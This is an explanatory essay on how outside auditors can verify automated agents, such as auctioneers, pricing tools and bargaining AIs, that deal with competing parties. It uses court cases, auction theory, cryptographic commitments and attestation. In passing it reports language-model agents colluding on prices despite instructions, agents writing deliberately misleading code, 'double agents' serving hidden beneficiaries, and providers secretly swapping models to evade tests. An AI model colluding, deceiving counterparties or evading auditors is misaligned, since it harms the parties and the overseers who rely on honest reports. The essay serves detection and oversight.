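# Third-party auditing of automated agents that deal with competing parties

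## Why competing parties need an outside auditor for automated agents

In third-party auditing of automated agents, an outsider examines software that deals with people or firms whose interests conflict. An automated agent is software that acts towards others without anyone approving each step, such as a pricing program of a few hundred lines or an AI system that haggles in plain English. Its principal is the person or organisation it acts for. The parties are everyone with a stake in its conduct: the operator who runs it, the principal, and their rivals. A third-party auditor is neither the operator nor one of the parties dealing with the agent.

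Suppose two rival sawmills, A and B, sell the same grade of timber through one automated auctioneer. Both send a sealed offer for each order, and the auctioneer's stated rule is that the lower offer wins and is paid the price of the higher one. If A offers £80 and B offers £85, A should make the sale at £85. But the auctioneer could charge the buyer £85, tell A that B offered £81, pay A £81 and keep the £4. A is still paid more than it offered, B loses the sale as it would have anyway, and the buyer pays the correct price, so none of them sees anything wrong. Over 10,000 such orders the auctioneer keeps £40,000, and nobody else holds both offers. A could ask B what it bid, but B does not want to reveal its prices to A, and rivals who regularly exchange offers risk a competition case themselves.

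### Three arrangements

The sawmills share one agent. Each party can also send its own agent, or the parties can sign a pact that limits which agents each may send.

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models spent a week trading the belongings of 69 employees. Each employee had their own agent, and nobody intervened once the bargaining began. The agents struck 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then exchanged the goods. In parallel runs, a coin toss decided whether a person was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model, or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The same broken bicycle, with the same buyer and seller, sold for $65 when Opus represented the seller and $38 when Haiku did.

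Shared agents already handle far larger sums. Google's ad exchange, AdX, auctions advertising space for competing publishers as each web page loads and takes a 20% fee. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema held that Google had illegally monopolised the markets for ad exchanges and for publisher ad servers, the software publishers use to manage their advertising space. The US Department of Justice (2025) had also alleged "anticompetitive auction manipulation".

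A shared pricing service is a less obvious case, since each customer may think of the software as its own. RealPage sells programs that recommend rents to competing landlords. According to the US Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), the programs drew on rivals' nonpublic data, such as executed leases and occupancy projections, and aligned the landlords' prices. RealPage settled without having to admit wrongdoing, and a judge approved the settlement, WSOC-TV reported. Automated dispute resolution is at a much earlier stage. The American Arbitration Association-International Centre for Dispute Resolution (AAA-ICDR, 2025) opened an AI arbitrator to two-party construction disputes argued on documents alone. A human arbitrator reviews the outcome it generates. By March 2026 it had not issued an award, according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026).

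The clearest worked example of the pact is theoretical. In *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz treat the choice of agent as a game that the principals play before their agents meet. In one example, two firms are about to bargain over a contract. Each picks a strong, costly model or a cheap one, and Firm 2 may add a market-price tool that improves its bargaining position. The payoffs are invented for illustration. The table compares the outcomes with no pact, with a pact to use strong models and no tool, and with each of the two most tempting ways to break that pact.

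| What the firms deploy | Firm 1 gets | Firm 2 gets | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pact: both use cheap models, Firm 2 adds the tool | 3.90 | 3.90 | 7.80 |
| Both keep the pact | 3.91 | 4.23 | 8.14 |
| Firm 1 secretly uses the cheap model | 4.84 | 2.24 | 7.08 |
| Firm 2 secretly uses the cheap model and the tool | 2.51 | 5.04 | 7.55 |

Both firms do better under the pact than without it, but each could do better still by cheating. Firm 1 gains 0.01 by signing and a further 0.93 by cheating, while Firm 2 gains 0.33 by signing and a further 0.81 by cheating. A narrower pact, which bans only the tool, leads both firms to choose cheap models and raises the total to 8.47. Firm 2 then gets 3.85, slightly less than with no pact, so it would probably want payment to sign. It would gain only 0.05 by switching the tool back on, but Firm 1 would lose 0.72, so a small temptation to cheat does not mean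 that a breach would do little harm.

Madmon and Tennenholtz consider a platform that controls which tools the agents can reach, which makes a ban largely self-enforcing. When each firm runs its agent on its own machines, someone has to check that the firms are complying. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), written for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call the general setting "federated governance", in which several organisations deploy agents into a shared environment under agreed rules and none of them can control the whole. They leave out the case where a human principal breaks the agreed rules, but that case is the main reason for a pact to have an auditor.

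### Five promises

Parties may ask an auditor to confirm any of five promises:

- The agent follows its stated rule. The sawmills' auctioneer broke this promise when it paid A £81 instead of £85.
- The agent treats the parties evenly. An auctioneer that gave B an extra minute to submit its offers would fail here, even if it then picked the winner correctly.
- The agent keeps each party's secrets. If the auctioneer leaked A's £80 offer before the deadline, B could offer £79 and take the order.
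- The agent serves its principal loyally. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term "double agents" for software that appears to serve its user while favouring someone else, such as its developer or an advertiser. They call these hidden beneficiaries "shadow principals".
- The agent takes no part in market collusion, which is coordination among competing agents or firms at the expense of others, such as keeping prices high.

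Few agents owe all five duties. An auctioneer must treat the two mills evenly, but a bargaining agent has no such duty to its opponent, and its principal could fairly object if it tried to be even-handed. Loyalty can also conflict with the ban on collusion, because two loyal pricing agents both earn more for their principals when prices stay high. An auditor who confirms only that a pricing agent is loyal therefore tells its customers very little about whether it colludes. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) reviews laboratory experiments and a study of German petrol stations in which pricing algorithms reached prices above the competitive level. *The Market Is the Reward* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) cites later work in which language-model agents colluded tacitly in pricing games even when instructed not to.

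Loyalty is also easy to confuse with skill. Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that the Haiku agents favoured anyone but their own principals; they were worse at bargaining. A loyal agent may also misjudge what its principal wants, so a finding of loyalty does not rule out a poor result. Chen and colleagues report a trial called Project Swap, in which agents traded books for 201 people. Based on participants' own rankings of the books, their results scored 0.55 when 0.89 was attainable, and 85% of the shortfall came from the agents' imprecise picture of people's preferences.

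### Why the parties cannot check for themselves

People seem to be bad at judging agents by their results. Across Anthropic's four runs, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller for the same item, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. But participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 is the even midpoint. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred the results of their Haiku run. These were volunteers from one company trading small items. A firm with a purchasing department would watch its prices more closely, but it would still see only its own side of each deal.

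Looking inside the agent is harder because operators treat their code as a trade secret, and rivals have good reason to keep their pricing methods from each other. Hadfield and Koh point to theoretical work in which programs that can read each other's source code sustain cooperation where ordinary players would not. In principle, two firms could use such programs to police a pact without an outsider. But each would have to give its code to a competitor and trust that the competitor runs the code it shared in return.

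Competing parties may also lack the expertise to check an agent themselves. Hadfield and Koh call the most advanced models "doubly-inscrutable" because nobody fully understands how such large networks produce their outputs, and the companies that train them keep the data and methods private. Even conventional software can be too hard for a small party to use. In the Google case, the government asked the court to make Google publish its final auction logic as open source. The judge refused, mainly because the plaintiffs had never argued that the logic was part of the violation. According to the National Law Review's *Court Declines to Order AdX Divestiture in Google Ad Tech Case*, she also found the idea impractical. One function of the ad server depends on a daily computation that runs for ten hours across 4,000 machines, and smaller publishers would have struggled to operate the code.

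The parties also suspect each other. If A sends an engineer to inspect the auctioneer's records, the engineer sees B's offers. If the engineer reports that the auctioneer favours B, B will suspect a tactic, and if the engineer finds no problem, B will wonder what A learned from the records. An outsider can read both sets of offers and tell the mills only whether the auctioneer applied the rule. Both mills can accept that narrow answer, provided they believe the outsider.

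### Reputation without a lasting identity

The parties could do without an auditor if cheating agents reliably lost their customers. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models when that threat is enough to deter cheating. An agent's reputation has a level (how good its ratings are) and a maturity (how long a record supports them), and both bring in business. In each period, the agent either acts honestly or takes a share of the value customers have entrusted to it and restarts from a penalised state, perhaps under a new name. Cheating is profitable when the sum taken exceeds the lost future income, the cost of restarting and any forfeited deposit combined.

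Whether cheating pays can depend on how quickly an agent can rebuild its trade under a new identity. For example, ignoring interest, an agent might earn £1,000 a month, have the chance to steal £12,000, and be able to get a new identity for £100. If the new identity earns nothing for the 18 months it needs to win back its trade, cheating costs £18,100 and the agent stays honest. If it needs only six months, cheating costs £6,100 and the agent takes the money. A deposit of more than £5,900 would make cheating unprofitable again, although Gatta and colleagues note that deposits also make honest operation more expensive. A good reputation also adds to the temptation, since it brings in more business to steal from.

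Markets with cheap identities are no longer hypothetical. Gatta and colleagues describe three pieces of infrastructure for trade between agents:

- x402, launched in May 2025, lets software pay for online services in digital currency.
- ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, sets up registries of agents' identities, reputations and validations.
- ERC-8183, proposed in February 2026, holds a client's payment until an evaluator accepts the work.

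Anyone can create an identity in such a system at little cost, with no verified person behind it. One owner can also run many identities and have them rate each other.

Instead of renaming an agent, an operator can keep its name and change the model behind it. In Anthropic's experiment, the same person's agent ran on Opus in one market and Haiku in another. Anthropic disclosed this in its write-up, but participants did not know it during the experiment. The stronger model's record is poor evidence of how the weaker one will perform. Hadfield and Koh argue that agents currently lack, and will need, the kind of identity and registration systems that people and companies have. One option they discuss is to register each agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for it. They also warn that, without robust record-keeping, agents might erase or falsify their histories.

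Registration would help against agents that vanish, but it would not help the sawmills. Their auctioneer could keep one name for twenty years without losing a customer, because its customers never see the missing £4. Deposits have the same problem, because someone has to establish that the agent cheated before anyone can seize a deposit. Google cannot simply take a new name either, yet The Indian Express' *Google should relax ad tech rules, appoint antitrust monitor, US judge finds* reported that Brinkema still thought a monitor necessary given the "gravity" of Google's violations.

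### Announcement and verification

An auditor's work depends on announcement and verification. Announcement means telling the parties, before the agent acts, its conduct rule (a testable statement of what the agent will and will not do), its version, or the policy for inspecting it. Verification means using evidence to check whether what happened matches what the operator announced.

A firm can easily make a false promise if nobody checks whether it is kept. In the bargaining pact, Firm 1 can promise to use the strong model, then use the cheap one and gain an extra 0.93. An honest firm would publish the same promise, so Firm 2 learns nothing from it. A public promise may expose a cheating firm to a lawsuit, but only if someone can show that the firm broke it.

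Checking without an announced rule fails for a different reason. Suppose an auditor obtains the auctioneer's complete records and finds that it added 5% to each of B's offers before comparing them with A's. This could be favouritism, or a reasonable allowance for B's slower deliveries. The auditor cannot tell which from the records, because the auctioneer never told the mills which adjustments it would make, and it could write a rule afterwards to fit whatever it did.

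The RealPage settlement's limits on training data are much easier to check than an instruction to compete fairly would be, because an examiner needs only dates and lease files, not a theory of how the software sets rents. RealPage may train its models on nonpublic data only if the records are at least 12 months old and do not come from active leases. Any lease record aged 16 months or more counts as inactive. Training on a ten-month-old record is therefore a breach, while training on a 14-month-old record is a breach only if the tenant's lease is still running. A 17-month-old record passes this test.

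Brinkema's remedy for Google requires both an announcement of the rules and a way to check them. Google must document how its ad server selects advertisements. For each advertisement, it must also supply a data file with the candidate prices, any adjustments, and the reason the winner won, so publishers can do part of the checking themselves. A monitor with access to Google's documents, employees and source code can test whether the files are true, which no publisher could do alone. The order also provides for an internal compliance officer, but that officer is a Google employee and therefore not a third-party auditor.

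### Market collusion and auditor collusion

Market collusion is between competitors and harms their customers, such as renters in the government's case against RealPage. In auditor collusion, an auditor agrees, openly or tacitly, to misreport in a party's favour. It harms everyone who relies on the report, possibly including the competitors themselves. If the sawmills' auctioneer pays its examiner to overlook the £4, A loses even if both mills price honestly. Two mills could also fix their prices while an honest auditor checked only the auction rule. The worst case combines both kinds of collusion, with colluding firms bribing an auditor to certify that their agents price independently.

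The monitors in the RealPage and Google cases both come out of litigation. RealPage's monitor serves for three years, which the government may extend by up to 18 months, while Google's remedies run for six years. Neither case creates an assurance scheme, meaning a standing arrangement that appoints auditors, sets their standards and issues or withdraws certificates, so the two sides also end up disputing who the examiner should be. In one court filing, Google offered a monitoring trustee the access "needed to show trust", on terms that Google proposed. *DOJ, Google Differ On Ad Tech Fix Timing, Oversight* (Koenig, 2026) reported in October that the remaining disputes were largely about how long Google has to make the changes and who will monitor it. In November the parties were still working through the final judgment, according to Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing*.

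## Stating the conduct rule and announcing it

An auditor cannot test whether an agent is "fair", because the operator and each party may mean something different by the word. A usable conduct rule has a scope, a breach that an examiner can measure, and a named source of evidence. The sawmills A and B might write two of the promises they want from their shared auctioneer like this:

| | Even treatment | Confidentiality |
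|---|---|---|
| Scope | Every timber order open to both mills, from first notice to payment | Every offer, from its arrival until a year after the order, and every message the auctioneer sends to anyone, including its operator's staff |
| Breach | The auctioneer notifies one mill more than a second before the other, accepts an offer after the deadline, or picks a different offer or price when an examiner reruns the order with the mills' names swapped | Before the deadline, a message to one mill changes when an examiner reruns the order with the other mill's offer altered. After the deadline, the auctioneer tells a mill more than whether it won and what it will receive |
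| Evidence | Time-stamped records of notices and offers, matched against the mills' own copies, and a test copy of the software | A complete record of outgoing messages, a log of who opened the offer files, and a test copy of the software |

Wording the definition of a breach takes most of the effort. No network delivers two messages at exactly the same instant, so without the one-second tolerance the auctioneer would break the rule every day. A rule that required only equal average delays would be too loose, because the auctioneer could favour B on large orders and A on small ones. If the rule allows for B's slower deliveries, the examiner has to swap the delivery times along with the names.

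The rule above lets each mill learn whatever it can work out from its own result, because an auctioneer that promised never to reveal an offer would break that promise on every honest sale. When A wins with an offer of £80 and receives £85, it learns that B offered £85. With three or more mills, the winner learns the second-lowest offer but not whose it was. If an employee breaks the rule by phoning B with A's price, reruns and message records will not catch it, although an auditor might notice B repeatedly undercutting A by a pound.

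### The rules for Google's ad exchange

In the Google case, the government argued that Google could not be trusted to run its exchange, AdX, fairly and should have to sell it. Judge Brinkema replied that "lack of trust alone" cannot justify a forced sale, according to the National Law Review's *Google Keeps AdX as Court Orders Behavioral Remedies in Ad-Tech Antitrust Case*. She chose conduct rules instead, including an even-treatment rule that requires AdX to supply bids to rival publisher ad servers on the same terms as to DFP, Google's own ad server. The data file for each advertisement and the monitor's access to source code provide the evidence of whether Google complies.

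The rule still needs to define "even" treatment. Google's Unified Pricing Rules stopped publishers from setting different minimum prices for different buyers. This formally treated every exchange alike, but it also prevented publishers from setting a higher minimum for AdX than for its competitors. Brinkema banned the practice. The plaintiffs' expert estimated that ending it would by itself cut AdX's fee from 20% to roughly 16.6%, in line with rivals, the National Law Review reported.

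In October 2026 the two sides filed a 41-page draft judgment containing their competing wording. AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments* found no major disagreement on the core rules but several disagreements about when they apply. The Justice Department would let publishers request their data while "considering or evaluating" a rival ad server. Google would release the data only after a publisher had decided to switch, when it could no longer help them decide. The department also wants to give Google six months to make AdX work with Prebid, open-source software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges, while Google wants twelve. None of this binds Google until 60 days after Brinkema signs the final judgment, and Google has said it will appeal.

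### The phantom bid

Some rules are clear and measurable, but the parties cannot tell from what they see whether the rules are being followed. Suppose an automated auctioneer sells one item in a sealed-bid, second-price auction, where the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding is simple because a bidder's own bid determines whether they win but not what they pay, so they can bid what the item is worth to them.

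Cho bids 100 and Diaz bids 70, so Cho should pay 70. Instead, the auctioneer invents a bid of 95 and charges Cho 95. To Cho, this looks like an honest auction in which Diaz bid 95. Diaz sees only a loss, which any winning bid above 70 would have caused in an honest auction. The auctioneer collects an extra 25, and neither bidder has any evidence against it. The sawmills' auctioneer did the same in reverse, understating B's offer to reduce what it paid A.

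Akbarpour and Li (2020), in *Credible Auctions*, call a deviation from the rules "safe" if everything each bidder might observe has an "innocent explanation", meaning that some set of bids from the other participants would have led an honest auctioneer to the same result. They quote a Connecticut auctioneer who always charged a trusting elderly customer his full mail bid, even when the next bid was considerably lower.

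Bidders' receipts therefore can't serve as the named evidence for a second-price rule. The auditor needs every bid and has to trace each one to a real bidder, because the invented bid of 95 will look like any other bid in the auctioneer's records.

### Which rules need an auditor

Akbarpour and Li call an auction credible if the auctioneer, who communicates with each bidder privately, does at least as well by following the rules as by any safe deviation. An auction is static if each bidder acts once, without knowing what the others have done, and strategy-proof if bidders can never do better than to bid their true valuation. Akbarpour and Li's trilemma is that no auction with all three properties can earn the seller the highest possible revenue on average. They prove it for auctions in which only the winner pays and the bidders' valuations are independent and follow the same distribution.

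| Auction | Static | Strategy-proof | Credible |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-price: sealed bids, winner pays own bid | Yes | No | Yes |
| Second-price: sealed bids, winner pays next bid | Yes | Yes | No |
| Ascending: price rises until one bidder remains | No | Yes | Yes |

The conflict arises because a strategy-proof auction has to base the winner's price on other people's bids. If Cho's price depended on Cho's own bid, Cho would gain by bidding less than the item was worth. But in a static auction, the auctioneer sees all the bids before it names a price, so it can overstate the ones Cho cannot see. A first-price auction avoids this problem because the winner pays their own bid, which Cho already knows.

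An ascending auction works because the auctioneer never learns how high the winner would have gone. Suppose each bidder's valuation is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and Diaz drops out at 70. The auctioneer can sell to Cho at 70, or pretend that someone is still bidding and push the price to 80. Cho's limit is between 70 and 100, so Cho has a two in three chance of staying in, and the bluff earns 53 on average, less than the 70 from an honest sale. Bluffing can earn more at low prices. If Diaz had dropped out at 30, pushing Cho to 50 would earn about 36 on average. The auction therefore needs a reserve, a minimum price below which the seller will not sell, and in this example the best reserve is 50.

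Parties who can choose the auction format can reduce the auditor's work. With a first-price rule, a winner can check the price against their own bid, but bidders must guess how far below their valuation to bid, which favours those with more experience and data. An ascending auction removes this guesswork but takes many rounds, and Akbarpour and Li note that some advertising auctions have to finish in milliseconds.

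These results depend on what the auctioneer wants. If Diaz bribes the auctioneer in a first-price sale, it can give Diaz the item for 70 and tell Cho that someone bid more than 100. A seller interested only in revenue would not give up 30 this way, but an auctioneer with a stake in one of the bidders might. Google runs both an exchange and a service that buys advertising through it, so an auditor would need to check compliance with an even-treatment rule there under any price format.

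An auctioneer that stands between buyers and sellers can also overstate the seller's price to the buyer and keep the difference. Akbarpour and Li describe a broker on a 10% commission who does this. The sawmills could not prevent it by switching to a rule that pays the winner its own offer. A would offer £80 and receive £80, while the auctioneer charged the buyer £85 and claimed that A had asked for that much. To detect this, the buyer and A, or an auditor, would have to compare the two receipts.

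*Dynamic Threats to Credible Auctions* (2025) also weakens the case for first-price auctions. If only the seller knows its costs, bidders cannot tell what reserve an honest seller would set, so the auctioneer can look at one bid and then quote the next bidder a higher reserve. In that setting, no static auction is both credible and revenue-maximising. A public announcement can help because an auctioneer that has published one reserve to everybody cannot adjust it for each bidder.

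### Fixing the rule and the bids in advance

An operator may not want to publish its rule before the agent acts. With a cryptographic commitment, a published code that fixes a hidden value, it can bind itself now and reveal the rule later:

1. The operator writes the complete rule in a file and adds a long random number.
2. It puts the file through a public scrambling function, called a hash function, which produces a short code. It publishes the code before bidding opens.
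3. After the auction, it gives the file to the parties or the auditor, who run the same function and compare the codes.

Changing even one character of the file would produce a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code. Without the random number, a rival who knew the rest of the file could find the reserve by trying every value from £0.01 to £100.00 and seeing which of the 10,000 codes matched. An operator can commit to an inspection policy in the same way.

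Cho and Diaz can protect their bids by each publishing a code and opening their bids only after both codes are public. The auctioneer then can't change Diaz's 70 to 95 or delete a bid it dislikes. But everyone has to see the same list of codes, or the auctioneer can show each bidder a different list. *Credibility Trilemma in Polymatroidal Service Markets* (2026) reviews auctions built on this idea. An early design used a blockchain, and Chitra and colleagues later showed that any public broadcast channel would work. Ganesh and Zhang extended the design to some sales with several winners, including those that simply cap the number of winners, but found that the design stops being credible under more complicated limits on who can win together.

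Commitments do not prove that every bidder is real. The auctioneer could enter codes for bids of 95 and 120 under invented names. If Cho's bid is 100, the auctioneer opens the 95, leaves the 120 sealed and charges Cho 95. It gains 25 this way. Requiring a deposit above 25, which bidders lose if they fail to open their bids, would make the trick unprofitable. The auctioneer could still enter only the 95, but it would have to guess that amount before seeing any bids. The phantom bid would work like a secret reserve of 95, which earns less on average than the best reserve.

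Opening the file also does not show that the auctioneer followed the rule in it. To check that, someone has to recompute the results from the real bids. Attestation, a signed statement from protected hardware, can help show which program ran. A commitment does not show that the rule is fair, either. An operator can commit to a rule that adds 5% to all of B's offers and then follow it perfectly.

### Proving that a hidden rule was followed

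Some operators never want to reveal their rule. For example, a buyer who learns a seller's reserve may be able to work out the seller's costs. The traditional solution is to give the secret to a neutral person. The poet Goethe did this when he wanted to find out what his publisher would pay for a poem. He gave his lawyer a secret minimum price. If the publisher offered at least that much, the sale would go through at the secret price. The lawyer leaked the figure, so the publisher could offer exactly that. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (Canetti, Fiat and Gonczarowski, 2023) retells the story to introduce a method that needs no such person.

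They use zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In their simplest example, a seller has one hidden price. Everyone first learns two randomly drawn numbers, g and h. The seller writes its price in binary and hides each digit separately. For each digit, it picks a secret random exponent, raises g (for a 0) or h (for a 1) to that power, divides the result by a large prime and publishes the remainder.

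Suppose the prime is 23, g is 2 and h is 3. A price of 5 is 101 in binary. If the seller picks the exponents 4, 7 and 2, it calculates 3⁴ = 81 for the first 1, 2⁷ = 128 for the 0 and 3² = 9 for the last 1. It then divides each result by 23 and publishes the remainders, 12, 13 and 9. The buyer cannot tell whether 12 stands for a 0 or a 1, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024 also leaves a remainder of 12. The seller could find the exponent 10 and later claim that the first digit was 0, but only because the prime is so small. Nobody knows a feasible way to find such an exponent when the prime is hundreds of digits long, so the seller cannot then change the price.

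The buyer now reports that the item is worth 4 to them, so there is no sale, and the seller must prove that its price is at least 5. A three-digit binary number is at least 5 exactly when the first digit is 1 and at least one of the others is 1. The seller therefore proves that it knows an exponent of 3 that gives 12, and another that gives either 13 or 9, without showing which. To test this, the buyer sends a random number, and a seller who knows no such exponent has only a negligible chance of replying correctly. The buyer learns only that the price is 5, 6 or 7.

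The same method can run a second-price auction with a hidden reserve. With bids of 100 and 70, there are three possible outcomes:

- If the reserve is 120, the seller proves that it is above 100, and there is no sale.
- If it is 85, the seller reveals it, and the winner pays 85.
- If it is 50, the seller proves that it is no higher than 70, and the winner pays 70 without learning the reserve.

A dishonest seller cannot raise the reserve to 95 after it has seen the bids.

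Sellers can also prove facts about a rule before anyone uses it. Canetti and colleagues describe a seller with two hidden prices, one for a 50% chance of winning an item and another for the remaining 50%. If the prices are 40 and 20, a buyer who values the item at 70 gets nothing by telling the truth, because half of 70 is less than 40. By claiming to value it at 80, the same buyer gets the item for 60. Telling the truth is always the buyer's best strategy only if the second price is at least as high as the first, and the seller can prove this without revealing either price. The general theorem covers any property that the operator can state formally, so in principle the sawmills' auctioneer could prove that its hidden rule ignores the mills' names. The auctioneer could not prove that the rule is "fair" without first defining the word formally, and Canetti and colleagues say that the lack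 of a precise statement to prove is a main obstacle to using zero-knowledge proofs in practice.

Canetti and colleagues say that a smartwatch could run their simple examples, although the general version needs more elaborate cryptography. Some drawbacks are harder to avoid. The security depends on mathematical problems that nobody has proved to be hard, and the simple examples would fail against a sufficiently powerful quantum computer. The seller must not choose g and h, because a seller who knew which power of g equals h could open every digit as either 0 or 1. Users also have to trust the software. Canetti and colleagues suggest that a reputable organisation could write it and independent experts could audit it, as with web browsers.

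That would still be a much smaller job for an auditor than inspecting every sale, and an auditor who never sees the secret price cannot leak it as Goethe's lawyer did. But the proof covers only what the seller did with the bids it reported. If the 95 came from an invented bidder, the seller can prove that it applied the rule correctly and still overcharge Cho. The basic method also hides only the rule, not the bids, so it would not suit two sawmills that refuse to show each other their offers. Other cryptographic protocols hide bids, but Canetti and colleagues warn that these give bidders more moves, including threats, and so weaken the auction's guarantees.

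### Amazon's soft reserve price

A pending lawsuit accuses Amazon of a practice very close to the phantom bid. On 31 August 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and 22 states sued the company over the auctions in which sellers buy advertisements beside its search results. Amazon had told advertisers that a winner pays "one cent more than the next highest bidder". The complaint alleges that from 2019 it secretly added a "soft reserve price", which one internal document described as an "invented auction participant". In Sponsored Products auctions, winners allegedly paid their own full bid 30–40% of the time in 2021 and about 80% in 2024. No court has ruled on the allegations.

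Amazon denies deceiving anyone but confirms that it uses soft reserves, which it describes as real-time estimates of what an advertising space is worth. It says a winner who bids more than the soft reserve pays the soft reserve, and a winner who bids less pays their own bid. If Cho wins with a bid of 100, Cho pays 95 when the soft reserve is 95, the same price as with the phantom bid, and 100 when the soft reserve is 120.

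An ordinary reserve is public before the auction, but according to PPC Land, the complaint alleges that Amazon applies the soft reserve after it has a winner and a runner-up. Amazon could resolve much of this problem by committing to each soft reserve before it looks at the bids, although it handles billions of bids a day and would need a very efficient way to do so.

An auditor would also struggle to establish which rule Amazon had announced. Amazon says that since 2018 its bidding tool has described a bid as the most an advertiser could pay, and that the outdated explanations remained in a few little-used videos and courses. The FTC alleges that Amazon repeated those explanations on its website and in sales presentations, and misled advertisers who asked directly whether the auction had changed. A single dated text, with a published code for each version, would have left less room for dispute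 about what Amazon had announced.

Even the one-cent sentence is too vague to audit. Amazon ranks advertisements by relevance as well as price, and says that in 2024 about 92% of the Sponsored Products advertisements it selected did not have the highest bid. Because the highest bidder usually loses, a testable rule would have to define "next highest bidder".

Amazon also argues that advertisers were not harmed, because the inflation-adjusted average cost per click stayed flat from 2019 to 2024 and because advertisers bid based on results rather than descriptions of the auction. The Next Web pointed out that advertisers could have received better value and still have been told something inaccurate. Flat costs may matter to damages, but they don't show that Amazon charged the price it announced. An auditor would check this by recomputing the price of a sample of sales from the bids, the rankings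 and the written rule.

CBS News' *FTC and 22 states sue Amazon over alleged secret ad surcharge scheme* reported that the plaintiffs want penalties, restitution and an order to stop the practice. In November they made further allegations public, including that Amazon had secretly raised some advertising prices by as much as 250%, according to Law360's *FTC Claims Amazon Inflated Ad Auction Prices By 250%*. Amazon says it has updated its help pages to explain reserve prices and that its own staff now regularly audit how it describes its auctions.

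## Checking that the agent that runs is the one announced

A precise, dated rule does little good if the operator announces one agent and runs another, as Firm 1 was tempted to do in the bargaining pact. To catch this, an auditor needs evidence of whether the announced agent is the one making the offers. This evidence can come from the agent's source code, a published fingerprint of that code, the hardware the agent runs on, or the agent's answers.

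### Reading the source code

An examiner who reads the code of the sawmills' auctioneer can find a line that adds 5% to B's offers, even if that line applies only to very large orders and has never run, and so would not show up in records of past sales.

Language models can do some of this reading. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested several models on 239 programs that play a repeated game in which each player can cooperate or betray the other. The models had to predict from the code whether each program would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time with the comments and program names removed, and 84% with every other name in the code scrambled as well. Newer models would probably do better, but 88% accuracy still means misjudging about 29 of the programs. The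 models did worse on programs that made random choices.

Those programs were not written to fool an examiner. In a separate experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some agents to use deception where it helped, and these agents sometimes wrote code that seemed meant mainly to mislead the opponent reading it. An operator with something to hide could also submit misleading code, or could show the auditor one program and run another.

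### Fingerprints and attestation

A code fingerprint is a short code computed from the agent's program file, of the same kind used in a cryptographic commitment. Once the auditor has examined a version of the agent and published its fingerprint, anyone with a copy of the file can confirm that nobody has altered it. This works well if the parties run the software themselves. The fingerprint proves much less if the agent runs on the operator's server, because the operator can give the correct fingerprint while running a different program.

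Attestation deals with this problem by taking the fingerprint on the machine that runs the agent:

1. The auditor sends the machine a new random number.
2. A protected part of the processor computes the fingerprint of the program it has loaded. It signs the fingerprint and the random number with a key that the operator cannot extract.
3. The auditor checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version it examined.

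The random number stops the operator from reusing an old statement. Attestation can also cover a model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its answers. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes attestation as the most robust protection against a provider that secretly swaps models. But attestation needs special hardware, a trustworthy list of correct fingerprints and an operator willing to take part. An auditor could supply the list after reading the code in confidence, so the operator would not have to show the code to rivals.

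The operator might still keep the certified auctioneer on one machine for the auditor and send real orders to another. To prevent this, the attested program can sign each result with a key that exists only inside it. *AEX* (2026) proposes signatures that tie each request to its answer, even when services in between have legitimately rewritten one of them. A signature alone shows only who issued the answer, and a provider could sign the output of a cheaper model, so the auditor would also want attestation.

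### Testing the answers

If the operator offers no attestation, the auditor can ask the running agent questions and compare its answers with those of the announced model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) does this with everyday questions that have one-word answers. It also calls the resulting pattern a fingerprint, though the match is statistical rather than exact. The paper cites Gao and colleagues, who tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models and found that 11 gave answers incompatible with the published weights. Some of the 11 may have been running a compressed version of the right model, which would still be a breach if the provider had announced the full version.

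Suppose the announced model outputs "apple" 60% of the time when asked to name a fruit, and a cheaper model does so 45% of the time. In 1,000 tries, the announced model will usually output "apple" about 570 to 630 times, so a count of 450 would reveal the substitution. But if the operator sends only a tenth of its requests to the cheaper model, the expected count is 585, which the announced model could easily produce by chance. The auditor would need about 10,000 questions to detect the difference with reasonable confidence.

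Some older tests use unusual prompts that a dishonest provider can learn to recognise and pass to the correct model. Everyday questions are harder to recognise, but a provider that recognises the auditor's account can still treat it differently. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* concluded in 2025 that no software-only test worked reliably against a determined provider.

### Why the same model can behave differently

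Reading the code of a simple pricing program may be enough to predict every price it will set. But the code that runs a language model reveals very little about how the model will behave, because that depends on the weights, which nobody can read as a list of rules, and on whatever text the operator gives it.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested language-model agents in two games, including one in which rival firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. The agents tended to cooperate when they had the opportunity, which in this game means producing less to keep the price up. But the results depended on the prompt, the context and the exact model. So an auditor who has confirmed only which model is running doesn't know whether the agent will compete.

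The announcement has to cover everything that can change the agent's conduct:

| Part of the agent | A change that matters | What the auditor can check |
|---|---|---|
| Program | New code adds 5% to B's offers | Attested fingerprint of the program |
| Model | The operator installs a smaller one | Attested fingerprint of the weights, or a sample of answers |
| Instructions | A new line tells the agent not to undercut a rival | Fingerprint of the full standing instructions |
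| Tools | The operator connects a feed of market prices | List of permitted connections, which the attested program enforces |
| Memory | The agent starts with notes on a rival's past offers | Dated copy of everything it can look up |

In the bargaining pact, attesting the program and the weights would reveal Firm 1's cheap model, but not Firm 2's market-price tool if the program reads its list of tools from a separate settings file.

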